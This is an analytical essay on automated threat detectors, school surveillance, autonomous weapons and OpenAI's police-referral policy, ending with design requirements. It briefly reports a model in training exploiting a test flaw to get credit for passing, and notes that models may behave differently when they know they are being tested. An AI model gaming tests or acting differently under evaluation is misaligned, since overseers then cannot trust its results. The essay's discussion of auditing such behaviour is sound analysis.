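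### Goodhart's law and ordinary error

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone starts optimizing for it. AI developers encounter this when they train a model to raise a score that stands in for good work. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training to write code that would pass a set of tests. The model found a flaw that let its program quit before all the tests had run and still get credit for passing. Because training rewarded anything that produced a pass, passing became weaker evidence that the code worked.

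Most of the detector failures happen without such pressure. Nobody at Kenwood High School was trying to make a bag of chips look like a gun, and people don't set off fireworks to trigger ShotSpotter. These failures happen because real threats are rare, the proxies are only loosely tied to them, and context can get lost between the alert and the action.

The two problems need different remedies. A loose proxy will probably stay about as loose, so a school can measure its scanner's errors in the fall, expect similar ones in the spring, and choose a response that suits them. When someone is optimizing for the proxy, past error rates may be a poor guide to future ones, because the optimizer keeps finding new ways to score well. The developer then has to correct the scoring, keep some tests hidden, or check how the model got its result.

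Detectors aren't entirely free of Goodhart's law. An attacker who knows about the cameras can keep a pistol hidden until the last moment, and New York's contract formula would reward SoundThinking for sending more doubtful alerts, although nobody has shown that it does. (Some writers use the term more broadly, for any choice based on the highest scores on a noisy measure. Nearly every false alarm would then be an example, and the term would no longer separate the two problems.)

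### Whether a measure deserves its name

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named for. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe something like anxiety directly and have to infer it from questionnaire answers. They check whether the score rises when people are anxious and stays low when they are merely tired. The "aggression" microphone that Kao and Gillum tested did badly on both kinds of check, because it missed some screams and reacted to coughs.

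A measure can be perfectly consistent and still fail in this way. If software at Willesden Green station detected every raised arm and nothing else, it would still be poor at detecting aggression, and better cameras wouldn't help.

Much of the problem comes from how these systems label what they detect. A camera system that detects raised arms could report "person with both arms raised." If it reports "aggression" instead, it adds a conclusion about what the person intends, and whoever gets the alert may assume that the software had grounds for it. The same problem arises when a company uses "accuracy" for a figure that measures how seldom customers complain.

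An autonomous system that locks a door or fires a weapon whenever it detects a certain shape treats that shape as a threat, even if the manual describes the shape in more modest terms.

### Drones and automatic locks

In November 2024, New York City announced that licensed officers would pilot police drones to some urgent calls, including ShotSpotter alerts. The alert helps determine where the drone goes, but people decide what happens next.

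Sending a camera drone in response to a doubtful alert is fairly easy to defend. Officers can't tell from a microphone whether someone is lying in the street or a child is lighting fireworks, but they might be able to tell from a drone's video. Sending the drone quickly could therefore give them more time before they have to decide whether to draw their guns. But it also means more police filming in neighborhoods that already have the sensors. The video could also mislead officers, since a phone may look at least as much like a pistol from above as it does on a school camera.

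*Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) describes school drones that can use force. After a remote launch, they can break through windows and help clear classrooms, and one fired inert gas at a mannequin in a demonstration. If a human pilots the drone, the main safeguard is the pilot's judgment. But the pilot sees the school through a camera, much as Omnilert's reviewers do, and has already heard that there is an attacker inside, so a student running with a phone could look like the attacker.

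The usual safeguard for automatic locks is a check before the doors lock. With Omnilert's system, someone verifies the alert and can then lock the doors with one click. Baltimore County's figures suggest how many lockdowns such a check can prevent. If the county received 5,000 alerts in two years and each had locked down a school, each of its 165 schools would have locked down about once every 12 school days on average. If the locks had responded directly to the software, before Omnilert's staff removed 96% of its flags, the average would have been about twice a day.

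The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does in response. If an outside door locks for two minutes while a reviewer looks at the picture, and people can still leave, a false alarm does very little harm. A lockdown announcement sends frightened students under their desks. A school could reasonably automate the lock and leave the announcement to a person. But even a locked door can do harm if it keeps a student outside with the attacker.

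### Weapons that fire when a reading matches

Some weapons already use force without anyone checking the sensor reading first. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement, weight or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile," a general description of the kind of thing it should hit. The definition includes weapons without AI, such as landmines.

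Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British group that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons, calls the profile a proxy. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything that weighs more than 10 kilograms. Its designers meant it for soldiers, but a child or a large dog also fits the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms, which excludes most people on foot but not a family car. Narrowing the profile, like lowering a scanner's sensitivity, reduces the number of wrong targets hit but increases the number of intended targets missed.

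The base rate matters too. Article 36 considers a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines and strikes once. Suppose 2 military and 18 civilian vehicles are in the area, and the weapon is equally likely to encounter any of them first. It then has a 90% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, even if it recognizes engines perfectly.

A person still makes a decision in these cases, but much earlier. Someone using an ordinary gun or bomb chooses a place and a time, while a commander using an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target without knowing what will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make while it is active would be lawful. A school principal would face a somewhat similar task if asked to approve in September every armed response that a camera might call for until June.

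Militaries make that judgment easier by restricting where they use such weapons. According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, and use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. With few civilians around, an object that triggers the weapon is more likely to be a real target, just as a detector's alarms are more likely to be correct when the base rate is high. Far out at sea, for example, a small object flying very fast toward a warship is probably a missile. But armies have used mines with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led to treaties against them.

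People are much harder to describe in a profile than missiles are. It is illegal to attack a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, and a fighter can start to surrender after someone has switched the weapon on. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects users can't sufficiently understand and predict. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons by target, duration, area and scale, and require supervision and a way to deactivate them.

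Lawyers disagree about what existing law already requires. Attackers have to direct their weapons at a "specific military objective," and SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that some people think a whole class of targets can count as a specific objective. On that reading, a weapon set to attack "tanks" might meet the requirement before anyone knows which tanks are nearby.

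Supporters of such weapons have reasonable arguments. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and Article 36 lists greater precision and less use of force among the advantages militaries see. Some suggest that a weapon could hold its fire when it recognizes an ambulance. Article 36 replies that the law presumes things to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, while this design would protect only what the sensors recognize. The design would also put protective emblems such as the red cross at risk if people learned that the markings stopped attacks.

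Goodhart's law also applies in war, because the enemy has a strong reason to learn the target profile and avoid it, or to make the weapon strike something else. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in combat than in peacetime. An error rate measured on a test range is therefore even less trustworthy than one measured in a school.

Keeping a person in the process may not be enough. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on governments to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are rules for it. A person can still reject a recommendation, so these systems aren't autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. But Skitka and colleagues' experiment on automation bias suggests that a hurried approval may not add much protection.

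### Software that reads what students write

Gaggle sells software that monitors students' online activity for schools and flags signs of violence. Words are a weak proxy for intent, because the same sentence can be a threat, a joke or a song lyric. Wilkins's *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests* summarizes the Milwaukee Independent's reporting on the software in several states. In Lawrence, Kansas, it flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and two-thirds were nonissues. Somebody judged the other third worth attention, a far better rate than the 1 in 272 from Dorchester County's weapon scanners, though an alert can deserve attention without involving a real threat.

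In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years. At least 72 of them, about one in seven, ended up arrested or hospitalized against their will under the Baker Act, a state law on involuntary mental health examinations. These figures show that an alert about a student's writing can have severe consequences. They don't support the article's headline about wrongful arrests, because they don't separate mistakes from cases where a student was in real danger.

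After friends teased her about her complexion, an eighth-grade girl in Tennessee replied with a crude joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, says that police arrested and strip-searched the girl, and that she spent a night in jail. Mathis blamed "stupid, stupid technology" that picks up words without context. Her criticism is partly fair, but the adults involved could have read the rest of the conversation. Wilkins reports that Tennessee and Florida require schools to tell police about students who hint at violence in any form. Such a law leaves a school little room to treat an obvious joke as a joke, even when a person has reviewed the alert and understood it.

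### The ChatGPT account that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI made nearly the opposite mistake. In June 2025, its monitoring software flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence. Employees debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), but the company only banned the account. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reports.

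The software had worked as intended. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral to police.

OpenAI described its rule publicly that August, two months after the ban, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in distress. The rule allowed referrals when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others," as quoted by the technology journalist Al-Sibai. Many people were angry that the company would report anyone's conversations at all, but six months later the anger was about a conversation it had not reported.

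OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before reviewers can identify a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to police if it found it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most worrying cases get a more detailed investigation. OpenAI still notifies police only when there is "an imminent and credible risk," but it now accepts weaker evidence of that risk.

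In a letter dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria began "several months ago," so the company had started to rethink its rule after the ban but before the attack. To catch this case, it would have had to review old bans under the new criteria. Such a review takes little effort for any system whose threshold changes.

The ban was a mild response, but it did nothing about the danger. It may even have made the user harder to watch. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

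OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the chats, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

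Even if the chat was very alarming, one terrible miss can't show where the threshold belongs, because we don't know how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. It is also uncertain whether a referral would have stopped an attack eight months later.

OpenAI now discloses many more decisions of this kind, but in little detail. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July through September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It didn't say how many led to arrests, or how many users and conversations they came from.

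If 1 in 100 of the people referred would otherwise have attacked someone, the 200 referrals would include two future attackers and 198 people who would have hurt nobody. Many people would accept that if police visited each person for a calm conversation. But one referral led to a Brazilian farmer spending 54 days in custody, accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He may be guilty, though his lawyer denies it. Holding all 198 harmless people for that long would add up to about 29 years in custody.

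The Brazilian case also shows how context can get lost. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man's lawyer says investigators received what his client typed but not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could make the messages look better or worse. For example, a question about violence means something different if the chatbot steered the conversation toward it.

In October, OpenAI announced some responses short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this keeps happening. Parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Telling a parent is more promising than a ban alone, because someone who knows the teenager can find out what is wrong.

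### Five design requirements

**The action should match the alert's precision.** The rule for setting a scanner's threshold implies that a weak signal can justify a bag search but not a drawn gun. Responding to an alert can also harm people elsewhere, such as the 911 callers in Chicago who waited longer while officers answered gunshot alerts. A fast response doesn't have to be forceful. A school can lock an outside door or send a camera at once, which addresses the objection that a real attack, like the 17-second shooting at Antioch High School, may leave no time for a gentle first step.

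This requirement is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent, such as one that handles a company's email and payments. A scanner makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so its owner can count how often it is right. An agent may do something it has never done before, and then its owner has no past results from which to measure precision. In that case, a more practical test is whether someone can undo the action.

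**Cancellations should go everywhere the alert went.** At Kenwood, the cancellation reached the principal's phone but not the officers in their cars. The recipients have to include everyone who got the alert secondhand, which in the Brazilian case would mean two governments. But a mistaken cancellation that reaches everyone could call off the response to a real gun, so police should treat a cancellation as new information, and a witness who can see a gun should be able to override it.

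A program can check an alert's status just before it acts, while a police officer has to rely on someone calling. But checking only helps if the action can still be stopped. A mine that has exploded can't be cancelled, and an AI agent that has passed part of its task to other programs may have no way to stop them all.

**Alerts should keep their uncertainty as they are passed on.** New York's police asked ShotSpotter not to use the label "probable gunfire," and Kenwood's possible gun became a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. In both cases, officers didn't get information that somebody earlier in the chain had. However, there is little evidence that this information would change what officers do, because nobody seems to have tested it. A stated probability can also mislead. The software reportedly gave the bag of chips a 90% chance of being a gun, and an officer who heard that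 number might have been more frightened. Constantly labeling alerts "unconfirmed" could instead teach people to ignore the alerts.

In one way this should work better for autonomous systems, because a machine can use a probability without getting frightened or bored. But an officer who hears "unconfirmed" can look around, ask a question and notice the chips. A weapon that receives a probability can only compare it with a threshold, unless its designers have given it a way to gather more information.

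**Someone independent should record the outcomes.** SoundThinking's 97% accuracy figure depended on customers' complaints, and outside auditors who looked at police records reached very different results. Independent records can also reveal problems that an accuracy figure would miss. In Chicago, the inspector general found officers citing an area's history of alerts as a reason to stop people. Joh argues that critics of police technology mostly look for technical flaws and so tend to propose technical fixes, but a more accurate microphone wouldn't necessarily change how officers use its past alerts.

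OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share. OpenAI can't publish people's conversations without violating their privacy, but an auditor could read a random sample in confidence. Some outcomes will still be unknown, because if police stop a man who might have attacked someone, nobody can find out whether he would have.

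Auditing an AI model is harder than auditing a microphone, because a capable model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. And if developers train the model on the auditor's results, they turn the audit into another score to optimize, so some of the results should stay out of training.

**Where, when and on what the system can act should be limited in advance.** The best evidence for this comes from military practice. Missile defenses with narrow targets and human supervision have caused much less concern than mines, which stay in the ground and can be set off by anyone. France's trial of camera software similarly barred operators from making a decision about an individual on the basis of an alert alone. But limits may leave the system idle exactly where it is needed. At Antioch, for instance, most of the cameras weren't running the software. Militaries also want weapons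 that can search a wide area because their targets move.

An AI agent with internet access can encounter almost anything, whereas a microphone has a fixed range and a missile defense has a known field of fire. The agent's owner can restrict which accounts it opens and how much money it spends, but would find it much harder to list in advance every situation in which the permitted actions would be harmful. Experience with gunshot sensors and school cameras helps least with this problem.
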